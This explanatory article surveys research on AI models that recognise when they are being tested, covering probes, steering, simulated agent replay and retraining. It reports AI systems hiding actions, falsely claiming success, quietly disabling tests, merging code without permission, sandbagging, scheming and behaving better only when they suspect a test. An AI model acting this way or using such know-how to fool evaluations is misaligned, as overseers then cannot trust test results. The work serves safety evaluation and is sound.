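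The forecasts were good at predicting which way rates would move. In 13 cases over three releases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts got the direction right in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts got it right in seven. Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts beat the assumption that nothing would change in 11 of 20 categories, and they were no better on average.

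The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations as well as in GPT-5.2's. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Using an older model's conversations therefore caused less error in this case, though OpenAI warns that this may not hold for a much more capable model. Calculator hacking also shows that test results can be badly wrong when the test's tools work slightly differently from the real ones, whether or not the model suspects it is being tested.

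Privacy limits which conversations OpenAI can use. The study covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers' own software. Any guarantee from the sampling applies only to the remaining conversations. Outside researchers have even less data, but OpenAI found that WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, still gives rough estimates. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

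Rare failures are a harder limit. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI suggests sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose all of these failures occur in one kind of conversation, which accounts for one in 10,000 conversations. The failure rate within that kind is then one in 1,000, and testing 3,000 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But the tester has to know which kind to look for, and has to search about 30 million conversations to collect 3,000 examples.

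For chats like those in the sample, regeneration comes close to restoring the fixed-oracle assumption, at least for a single reply. A tester can also regenerate the same reply as often as needed, which makes repeatability easy to handle. But regeneration does not restore accuracy, because a grader that misses a subtle lie before release will probably miss it afterwards too. The forecast can then match the measured rate while both are wrong.

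### Agent sessions with simulated tools

An agent's next step depends on files, servers and services that change as it works, so a saved conversation is not enough to replay its session. Running the new model on live systems would be realistic, but the model could do the damage the test is supposed to predict. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being evaluated at the time.

OpenAI's researchers therefore used another model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, its coding agent, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

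- the original session, so that it could reuse real results when the new model made the same tool call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely;
- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared the real ending of each session with a new one generated by GPT-5.5. With all four kinds of help, the win rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

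The original session becomes less useful as the new model departs from it, which limits the method in the cases that matter most. For example, if the older model never tried to copy its weights to another server, no record shows how that server would have responded. The simulator can look things up through read-only access, but it has to invent the result of any action that would change the outside world. The sample also contains only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code.

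Replay can restore the fixed-oracle assumption for work that stays close to what earlier agents did. But it can also reduce accuracy, because an invented tool result may cause or prevent a failure that a real one would not.

### Why a fooled judge is weak evidence

The win rate of 49.5% means that one judge could not tell the simulated sessions from real ones. GPT-5.5, the model under test, might have done better than this judge, which was based on its predecessor. Judges vary widely in skill. In an additional experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 judged ordinary Petri audits of itself to be more realistic than real conversations in 66% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 3%. A tester who relied on Haiku would have concluded that the audits were already realistic enough.

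*EvalDetectBench* found that a capable judge can also fail because the tester's questions do not suit it. Repeated tuning adds to the problem. OpenAI adjusted its simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool the judge, while also strengthening the judge, so the final simulator may avoid the cues this judge uses but still produce others.

Using the tested model as its own judge removes the difference in skill, but it gives that model some control over its audit. The model could mislead its testers by approving a scene it recognised as false, though Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no signs of this. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable check either, since *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without showing this in its reasoning.

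A judge that succeeds is more informative than one that fails. If it finds the test in 90% of pairs, the inputs must contain enough information to tell the test from real use, and a tested model with similar abilities could use that information too.

### Reviewing real use

Testers can avoid the problem of realism by reading what models do in real use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of evading oversight and of falsely claiming success, each in about 2% of sessions. Some agents merged code without permission or claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

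Reviewing sessions after the fact does not change their inputs, so every response is a value of f in deployment, and the fixed-oracle assumption is not needed for those sessions. With enough traffic, a review can also limit how common an undiscovered behaviour could be. OpenAI searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. Any kind that occurred in at least 3 in 100,000 conversations would almost certainly have appeared ten times or more. If OpenAI's search notices anything that appears ten times, any undiscovered kind is almost certainly rarer than that rate.

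The other two conditions are harder to meet in live traffic. Each situation occurs once, so a reviewer who sees a failure cannot tell whether the model fails in that situation every time or once in a hundred, unless someone regenerates the reply. Accuracy suffers because the reviewer often does not know the facts. For example, if an agent reports that it has checked a supplier's figures, the transcript may not show whether the figures were right.

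A review also comes too late to prevent the failures it finds. A developer can reduce the harm by releasing a model to a few users first, but those users may not be typical. Findings from one period may not hold in the next. In OpenAI's data, the typical category of misbehaviour varied more within a single release than between one release and the next, possibly in part because OpenAI kept changing the system prompt. Live traffic also contains no evidence about dangerous opportunities that have not yet come up.

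### Making real use look like a test

Developers could also make it harder for a model to be sure that an interaction is real. *Deployment Awareness* argues that evaluation awareness is less dangerous than it seems, and considers an AI that recognises most evaluations but not all. Such an AI takes a risk whenever it misbehaves, and the risk grows if real interactions look like tests.

The earlier formula for the gap between deployment and tests, (r − f) × (b − a), shows what this could achieve. In its example, the model failed in 2% of the interactions it took for tests and 10% of the others. If the developer raised f, the share of real interactions that the model mistakes for tests, from 10% to 80%, f would equal r and the gap would disappear. The failure rate in deployment would fall from 9.2% to 3.6%.

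This works only if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. If the 2% and 10% were swapped, the same change would raise the failure rate in deployment from 2.8% to 8.4%. QwQ-32B might react this way, since it forged more documents when its test awareness was higher. The developer would therefore want the model to believe someone may check its work, but not that its actions have no consequences. One honest way to do this is to review a random share of real sessions and tell the model so.

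Adding features of tests to real use is also not enough, because real use has features of its own. In the last section's made-up example, half of all real interactions had a long, untidy project history, compared with 5% of tests. That 45-point difference, and the largest gap in behaviour it allows, would remain even if a developer added a statement about grading to every real prompt. The model may also ignore such a statement. When the system prompt announced an evaluation, the model organism trained to mark its answers with a section sign still omitted it in more than a third of real conversations.

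## Can examining a model's internals make up for unreliable answers?

A tester with access to a model's internals need not rely on statements in the prompt. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. In Srivastava's notation, the response depends on z(x), the model's interpretation of its context. If the activations encode that interpretation, the tester can try to read it from them and identify the test responses the model gave when it interpreted the test as real use. The tester can also try to change the interpretation and see how the model then responds.

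Full control over z would solve the two-threshold problem. When the threshold is 4 in tests and 8 in deployment, test queries leave nine possible deployment thresholds. If the tester could set the model's belief to "deployment" and change nothing else, the model would answer prompts 4, 6 and 7 and refuse prompt 8, leaving 8 as the only possible threshold. Reading z helps less, because the tester still has to wait for the model to mistake a test for real use. Both approaches need the model's weights, which outsiders have only for open models.

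### How a probe for evaluation awareness works

The usual tool for reading is a linear probe. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built theirs for the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in four steps:

1. They collected pairs of texts that differ in one respect. In one set, both texts ask the model whether it knows that it is undergoing an evaluation, and one gives the answer yes while the other gives no.
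2. They ran the model on both texts and recorded the activations at the answer, in every layer.
3. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the "test" texts and over the "deployment" texts, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v.
4. To score a new prompt, they measured how far the activations at each token point along v, and averaged over the tokens.

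In symbols, with a(x) for the activations at one token of prompt x,

v = (mean activation on test texts) − (mean activation on deployment texts)

score(x) = average over tokens of a(x) · v / |v|

The researchers trained one probe per layer on each of six sets of texts, which gave 480 probes across 80 layers. For each set, they kept the layer that did best on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels prompts as testing or deployment. The six selected probes had AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.83. The top probe was trained on texts from that same dataset, so the runner-up, which was trained on the yes-or-no pairs and scored 0.816, is the better guide. A random direction scored 0.517, and classifiers that used only prompt length or special characters scored below 0.6. Because the same prompts were used to choose the layer and to compute the final score, the runner-up's score is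 somewhat inflated, but probably not by enough to explain its lead over these baselines.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the yes-or-no probe to four existing tests of deception. It labelled 100% of prompts as test-like in an insider-trading scenario, 94% in a test of deliberate underperformance and 81% in a role-playing test, but only 37% in a set of short, more realistic situations.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the probe signal grows with model size along a predictable curve, a power law. If so, developers could forecast evaluation awareness in models they have not built yet.

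The evidence for that curve is weak. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, which did not follow it, citing earlier work that found benchmark contamination in them. They also measured the signal as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that ranks most tests below real use counts as much as one that ranks them above. Such a probe carries information, but the result is odd for a tool meant to detect the belief "this is a test".

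In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested more sizes within each family on the same 400 prompts. Across six Qwen 2.5 models, the best AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.79, fell to 0.69 at seven billion parameters and then partly recovered. In three Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily with size, from 0.76 to 0.59. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the prompts and found none. Chaudhary and colleagues used different Gemma models, so the two results can both be accurate, but the law is not a safe basis for forecasts because it fails in two families.

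### Does the probe read a belief?

A model computes its activations from its input, so if test prompts and real prompts differ, the activations will normally differ too. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting where a prompt came from, even if the model infers nothing from the difference.

The smallest Llama model Manek tested may be an example. It had the strongest probe signal of all 11 models, with an AUROC of 0.87. But when he asked it to classify the same prompts, it was right 51% of the time and gave a usable reply to only 60% of them. The model may simply be bad at following instructions. Either way, a tester can't infer from the probe result what this model would do with the information.

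Devbunova's finding that a standard probe mostly detects benchmark format supports the same conclusion. Her retrained probe largely avoids this mistake, but it labelled none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests. The model may not recognize those prompts as tests, or the probe may have learned what its sources look like, since its training and test prompts came from the same few sources. Nguyen and colleagues found that a different probe, on a larger model, classified most deception prompts as tests. Testers who relied on different probes could therefore reach nearly opposite conclusions about safety tests.

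The broadest recent comparison is *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026), which studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It built probes from 16 pairs of short sentences that Hua, Qin and colleagues wrote for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). One sentence in a pair might tell the model it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probes then had to separate real conversations from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure.

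In every model, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer. It did much worse in other layers, and fell below chance in several. In the largest model, it scored about 0.8 in the earliest layers, which have done little processing, and close to chance after that. The early signal seems to reflect wording more than a conclusion the model had reached about its situation, although the signal reappeared in the middle layers when the researchers averaged over all tokens.

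They also had another model judge whether replies to 1,000 MASK prompts, three per prompt, showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed none, and explicit statements of it were extremely rare. The judge's scores had almost no relation to the probe's scores on the same prompts. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well as the probe.

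Heidari and colleagues conclude that what a model represents differs from what it states in its replies. That is plausible, but this correlation is weak support for it, because too few replies mentioned a test for the correlation to be high. For the model that mentioned tests most often, the judge flagged 6.1% of replies. Even a probe that ranked all of these above all the others would reach a correlation of only about 0.41. For the model that mentioned tests least often, with 0.17% flagged, the ceiling is about 0.07. All the prompts also came from a benchmark, so the comparison could not show whether both measures rise when a model moves from real use to a test.

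### Steering towards deployment

Researchers change a belief by scaling the same direction v and adding it to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes its reply. If v represents "this is a test", subtracting it should make the model respond as it would in deployment.

Checking this requires a model whose deployment behaviour is known. Hua and colleagues therefore trained a model organism that writes type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds) in evaluations but not in deployment. According to Donnelly and colleagues, who summarise the work, the organism treats any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering it towards deployment reduced the type hints, a sign that the steering moved its behaviour closer to its deployment behaviour.

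A tester could also simply tell the model that it is in deployment, so steering is worth the trouble only if it achieves something that a prompt does not. Donnelly and colleagues compared the two on their own organism, the version of Qwen3.5-27B that adds a section sign to its answer when it takes a prompt for a test. They made their steering direction from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs and added it at six layers, at a strength chosen to preserve the model's performance. These are some of the results:

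| Share of answers with the mark | No statement | Told "deployment" | Told "not an evaluation" | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| SG-Bench (multiple-choice safety questions) | 18.9% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues) | 11.7% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

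On this model organism, steering beat the "deployment" statement on all 14 datasets. But the statement "not an evaluation" did at least as well as steering on 13 of them, and far better on exam-style questions.

That ranking might not hold for a strategic model. Testers can write anything in a prompt, so a model that accounts for this has reason to doubt a claim that nobody is testing it. Steering does not depend on the model believing that claim. The organism had no such reason for doubt, so the experiment doesn't show which method would work better on a model that has one.

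Nguyen and colleagues also found prompts more effective than steering in an experiment on hidden capabilities. They instructed Llama to underperform on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about two percentage points. Adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested deployment recovered 83%, or about 36 points.

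Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many components that people can label, fell in between. The best feature recovered 25%. One of the more effective features, which recovered almost 22%, was labelled "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions", and the researchers had included it as an irrelevant control. It recovered more than several features whose labels mentioned accuracy and truthfulness. The labels may be misleading, or the model may have followed the instruction less reliably simply because steering disturbed it. Either way, a change in behaviour in the hoped-for direction is not good evidence that the intervention changed the intended belief.

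Heidari and colleagues tried steering four of their models. Pushing activations towards "evaluation" raised the judge's awareness score by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in one model, and by about 0.7 and 0.2 in two others. In the fourth, the effect was irregular and many settings produced empty replies. Steering towards deployment, which is what a tester needs, did not consistently lower the score, because there was almost no stated awareness to remove. The increases are also ambiguous, because the researchers made the steering direction from sentences about evaluators and users. Adding it may lead a model to talk about evaluation without believing it is being evaluated.

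The difficulty for query learning is that the tester wants f(x, deployment), but steering produces the output of an altered system, whose activations may not match any that occur in real use. If the tester steers the two-threshold model and it then answers prompt 8 as well, the threshold looks like 9. Either the model never refuses in deployment, or the steering has also weakened its tendency to refuse.

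A few responses from real use, or a comparison with random directions of equal size, would help to tell these apart. If the unmodified model refuses prompt 8 in deployment but answers it under steering, the intervention did more than change the belief. Without such checks, the tester should treat a failure under steering as a lead and try to reproduce it in the unmodified model with a more realistic prompt.

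### A hidden mark that no method found reliably

Most studies of probes label each prompt by its source, so they do not show whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. The organism's section sign provides a label for this recognition, so Donnelly and colleagues tested whether existing methods could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They prepared every method on the original Qwen model, so none had any information about what the sign means. A tester who suspects that a model has an unspoken belief, but has no examples of it, is in a similar position.

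They tried three kinds of method:

- **Linear probes.** Four of the ten came from contrasting sentences, including Hua and colleagues' pairs. The other six came from the original model's reasoning, at points where it mentioned a test.
- **The Jacobian Lens.** A model's last layer turns activations into probabilities for the next word. This method estimates which words a middle layer is already leaning towards, by replacing the remaining layers with an average linear approximation of their effect. The researchers compared the weight on words about evaluation with the weight on words about deployment, in 22 variants.
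- **Activation Oracles.** An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model with extra training in answering questions about activations. The researchers fed it the organism's activations and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

All three methods worked best just before the organism started to reason. The table gives AUROCs at that point for the best version of each method. The last dataset, Triggers, contains Abdelnabi and Salem's harmful requests with fictitious names.

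| Dataset | Best linear probe | Best Jacobian Lens variant | Best Activation Oracle variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The BBH figures are weak evidence about recognition. Prompts in that dataset begin with one of two words, and the opening word alone predicts the mark with an AUROC of 0.97. Without BBH, the three methods' medians fall to 0.53, 0.66 and 0.56. Even these are inflated, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best version of each method after seeing the results. On Triggers, none of the three methods was distinguishable from guessing.

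Even the highest median AUROC, 0.72, would be of little use in practice. If the scores for marked and unmarked prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, a tester could catch about a third of the prompts that the organism recognised while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Using this to remove spoiled runs from a safety test would leave most of them in.

The probe made from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs did no better than chance as a detector on the three datasets other than BBH, scoring between 0.44 and 0.49. Yet steering with the same direction changed how often the mark appeared in answers to HarmBench's harmful requests, from 5.0% to 40.8% when steering one way and to 0.2% the other way. A direction can evidently influence a behaviour without showing when it will occur. A tester therefore cannot validate a probe as a detector by showing that it steers, or assume that a probe that detects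 well will also steer well.

### Is the mark a fair label?

The main evidence for the mark is that it responds to statements about evaluation. Telling the organism it was not in an evaluation cut the mark to below 1% on every dataset, so the mark cannot be just a reaction to multiple-choice formatting. The mark is also stable when the organism answers the same prompt again.

But the mark may record a different kind of recognition from the one these methods look for. It follows the original model's remarks about test questions, not its suspicion that the user is evaluating it. On Triggers, the original model voiced that suspicion in 27.0% of its reasoning, but the organism marked only 4.8% of its answers, so a probe that detected suspicion perfectly could still score poorly. The failure on Triggers, which is one of the datasets that lower the medians, is therefore weaker evidence against the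 methods than it first appears.

Training may also have changed how the organism represents its situation, so methods prepared on the original model may no longer fit. A probe trained on the organism's own marks might do better, but it would not help someone testing an ordinary model, which produces no marks to train on.

In other ways the experiment was easier than the real problem. The organism relied on conspicuous cues, signalled its verdict openly and had no incentive to hide anything from a probe. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which altered activations evaded safety probes without removing the harmful behaviour. The result concerns one organism, and Donnelly and colleagues do not claim that the information is inaccessible. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who uses a probe reading as evidence that a particular model did not recognise a particular test.

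### How much data a good probe would need

Suppose a tester did have a good probe. Srivastava asks how many samples would then be enough to estimate the failure rate in deployment. He treats z as having two values, which here mean that the model takes an interaction for real use or does not. Let α₁ be the share of interactions taken for real that the probe flags, and α₀ the share of the others that it correctly leaves alone. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. His theorem states that

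m ≥ 18/(γ²ε_R²) × ln(12/η)

samples from deployment, and as many from tests, are enough to estimate the failure rate to within ε_R, with a probability of at least 1 − η. A probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases has γ = 0.8. For an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence, both ε_R and η are 0.05, and

m ≥ 18/(0.64 × 0.0025) × ln(240) = 11,250 × 5.48 ≈ 61,700

That makes about 123,000 samples in total. Halving the tolerated error would quadruple the number.

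The theorem takes the probe's quality as known, because the tester has to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the model takes 10% of a set of interactions for real use. A probe that is right 90% of the time flags 9% of the set correctly and another 9% by mistake, or 18% in all. The correction recovers the truth:

(0.18 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 10%

Suppose α₀ is really 85% but the tester still believes it is 90%. The probe then flags 22.5%, and the same correction gives an estimate of 15.6%. More data would not remove this error.

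Nobody has measured γ for an ordinary model, because that requires knowing what the model believed in each interaction. Most published AUROCs compare the probe's output with the source of the prompt. The section sign is the nearest thing to a direct check, and on that evidence γ = 0.8 is optimistic. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, γ = 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96. An AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to a γ of about 0.3, for which the formula gives a sample size of roughly 400,000 of each kind.

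The proof also contains a mistake, because Srivastava's correction for the failure rates treats averages over flagged and unflagged interactions as totals. In the same 10% example with the accurate probe, if the model fails in every interaction it takes for real and in no others, the true failure rate is 10%, but his estimate converges to 1.2% however large the sample is. That error exceeds the five points the theorem allows, so the 61,700 figure is not a valid guarantee.

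If the tester has scored responses from deployment, the terms that involve the probe cancel in the repaired correction, and the estimate is simply the share of those responses that failed. By the standard inequality in Srivastava's proof, about 740 randomly chosen deployment responses then give the same accuracy and confidence without a probe. A developer with access to real traffic may be able to do this, provided the sample is representative and someone can judge the responses correctly. Outside testers usually cannot, and if they use a substitute for real traffic, the difference between the two adds another error.

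A probe could still be useful where a developer can run it on real traffic but cannot judge the responses, perhaps for privacy reasons. The developer would use the traffic to estimate how often the model takes an interaction for real use, and tests to estimate how often it fails in such interactions. This assumes that these failures are equally common in both settings. It also requires tests that the model takes for real use, so the limit on black-box testing applies again. If the model makes that mistake once in 10,000 tests, 61,700 tests contain about six useful cases. A probe with an α₀ of 90% would also wrongly flag about 6,200 other tests, and the developer could not tell the six useful cases from the rest.

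## What happens when test results are used to retrain the model?

A developer who finds a failure in a test usually trains the model to avoid it, then tests again. This loop has the same form as learning from counterexamples in Angluin's theory. The model itself is the hypothesis, as in the work of Braverman and colleagues, and the target is the behaviour the developer wants.

If the number of possible rules is finite, the loop is certain to reach the target under these conditions:

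- Every counterexample is true of the behaviour that the developer wants to correct.
- Each new rule fits all the counterexamples so far.
- The oracle returns a counterexample whenever one exists.

Each round then rules out at least the rule just proposed, and the loop stops only when nothing is left to correct.

Retraining can break the second condition, because a model may repeat an old failure while it learns to avoid a new one. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* reports a similar problem with language models that were asked to infer text patterns from counterexamples. The models sometimes proposed patterns that did not fit the examples they had already been given, so the researchers added a step that checks each proposal and asks for repairs. A developer can likewise rerun old tests after each round of retraining. The other two conditions are harder to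 meet when all the counterexamples come from tests.

### Which threshold a correction moves

Suppose the eight-prompt model starts with the same threshold, 8, in tests and deployment, and the developer wants it to refuse from prompt 4 onward. In tests, the model answers prompts 4 to 7, so the developer trains it to refuse them. These training examples all carry the context signal of a test, so they directly determine only f(x, test). The test threshold moves to 4, but the deployment threshold moves only as far as the training generalizes from tests to deployment.

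If it does not carry over at all, retraining itself creates the difference and produces the familiar model with thresholds of 4 and 8. The developer finds no failures in the next round of tests, and so stops.

A failure in real use does not have this problem, because it is a counterexample to the model's behaviour in deployment. Suppose nobody can write down the right threshold in advance, but someone can judge each reply. If the training process tries a threshold near the middle of the remaining range each time, it can proceed like this:

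| Deployment threshold tried | Failure in real use | Thresholds still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | answers prompt 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | refuses prompt 2 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | refuses prompt 3 | 4 |

Three corrections are enough wherever the right threshold lies, although actual training cannot place a threshold this precisely. But each correction comes only after a failure, here one harmful answer and two needless refusals. Someone also has to send the prompt and notice that the reply was wrong. A user who wanted the harmful answer has little reason to report it, so user complaints are probably better for correcting needless refusals than harmful answers.

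### Reasons to expect a correction to carry over, and reasons to doubt it

A model uses the same weights in tests and in deployment, so a change made in one context usually affects the other. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that training against bad behaviour reduced scheming in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini by a factor of 30, while the models' situational awareness increased.

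Better recognition of tests could explain the whole 30-fold drop in scheming only if the model recognised at least 97% of tests after training. Even if it never schemes when it recognises a test, the share of tests it fails to recognise would also have to fall 30-fold. Recognition could be that high if the model often recognises tests without saying so, but it seems more likely that the training partly reduced scheming itself and also increased recognition somewhat.

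The main reason for doubt is that training reinforces whatever produces a good score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. A language model can similarly learn to adapt to its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intentions. Retraining after a failure may then change only the model's belief about what graders reward in that kind of scenario.

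Højmark and colleagues took early and late versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused stage of training that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach one copy of each version that the grader rewards finishing the task, and another copy that it rewards honesty. Each copy then did a coding task that it could finish by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
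|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, but they show that a model can be honest in almost every run mostly because of what it believes about its grader. Schoen and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders, which Højmark and colleagues call preliminary support for their argument.

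*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong post, argues that much of the misbehaviour in ordinary use comes from habit rather than reward-seeking. On this view, models keep doing what was rewarded in training even where it is useless. The author accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, but finds that some habits continue even after a user makes clear that they are unwelcome. In the comments, one of the researchers behind the o3 experiment objects that the post relies too much on personal experience.

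The disagreement affects how to interpret failed tests when retraining the model. If the fault is a habit that appears in every context, a failed test is a valid counterexample for both testing and real use. If the behaviour depends on the grader the model expects, a failed test is reliable evidence only about situations in which the model expects a similar grader.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5's training

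As its training went on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often mentioned that it was being tested. *EvalDetectBench*, citing the model's system card, reports a rise from 20% to 80%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a final rate of over 80% on 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. These scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training. The rate was 100% on a set of scenarios about research sabotage but 10% on a set about financial crimes, so the 80% figure does not describe the model in general.

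The model's ability to recognise tests may have changed less than these remarks suggest. When the UK AI Security Institute asked an early version of the model to classify situations as tests or real use, the model did about as well as its predecessors. Anthropic infers that the ability may already have existed near the start of this stage of training, and that training made it more salient. Anthropic has no complete explanation, but expects the change to be related to broader safety training on behaviour similar to what Anthropic tests.

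Commentators disagree about how much of Sonnet 4.5's improvement was real. Pan, in an Alignment Forum post, argues that recognising tests made the model appear to behave better in alignment evaluations. Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, replies in effect that the model also improved in situations that could easily occur in deployment, where it had no way to know it was being tested.

Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test can leave too few to show that it rarely misbehaves. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 honeypots, but fewer than 20 remain after those runs are discarded. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of honeypots, and a model with that failure rate would have about a 10% chance of passing 20 in a row.

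Anthropic therefore steered the model away from 14 directions in its activations that seemed related to recognising tests or fiction:

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5, unmodified | Sonnet 4.5, recognition inhibited | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 0% misbehaviour | 8–9% at most | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 0% | a few percent at most | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | – |

Most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 remained on research sabotage, but the most effective direction removed most of it on the honeypots, which resembled the training scenarios. We would expect this if training on recognisable tests had partly taught the model to behave well in tests of that kind. The evidence is weak, because the 8–9% misbehaviour rate is the highest of many results and most directions produced 5% or less. But ten random directions produced no misbehaviour, so the increase was probably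 not just a result of disturbing the model.

When Anthropic repeated the experiment on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose more than in the final model, and in some cases it exceeded Sonnet 4's rate. Later training had therefore made the model more robust, even when its recognition of tests was inhibited. Anthropic concludes that this recognition explains only part of the improvement on some tests. It found no sign that the model was deliberately deceiving its testers, and suggests that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more salient.

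### Awareness that arises without alignment tests

Leaving alignment tests out of training would not necessarily stop a model from recognising them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examined the same capabilities-focused stage of o3's training. This stage used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well, and included no alignment environments. Even so, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model's reasoning identified an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In capability tests, that share stayed at zero.

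They also tracked metagaming, or reasoning about grading and oversight more generally. It increased even in a scenario where the length of the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain it. The next table compares the late version from this stage with the released o3, which had also had alignment training:

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
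|---|---|---|
| A coding task that cannot be done | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| A quiz where a high score has unwelcome consequences | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| A temptation to falsify logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

In the log scenario, which looks like a complete success, Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to do the right thing for the right reasons, or may have learned not to write down its metagaming. In the quiz, metagaming and misaligned actions rose together, so metagaming does not always come with better behaviour. In another FAR.AI talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker says some of the alignment training his team did on o3 at least doubled its evaluation awareness.

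### Why a falling rate is hard to read

Suppose a model recognises 60% of tests and says so in half of those, so 30% of its test runs contain such a remark. After retraining, only 6% do. The model may now recognise 12% of tests and still mention half of them, or it may still recognise 60% and mention only a tenth of them, since both would produce the same rate of remarks. If the model fails ten percentage points more often when it does not suspect a test, and never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate is 1.2 points higher in deployment than in tests in the first case and 6 points higher in the second.

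Retraining can produce a model that reacts to evaluation without saying so, as Donnelly and colleagues did on purpose with their model organism. On HarmBench, their training cut the model's remarks that it might be under evaluation from 14.0% to 0.5%, although it still reacted to statements about evaluation. A developer could do the same by accident if graders give lower scores to answers whose reasoning mentions a test.

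According to Donnelly and colleagues, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that models which learn in training how evaluations are designed may behave more safely on benchmarks even when their outputs never mention being tested. A developer who relied on such mentions to find spoiled results would miss this effect.

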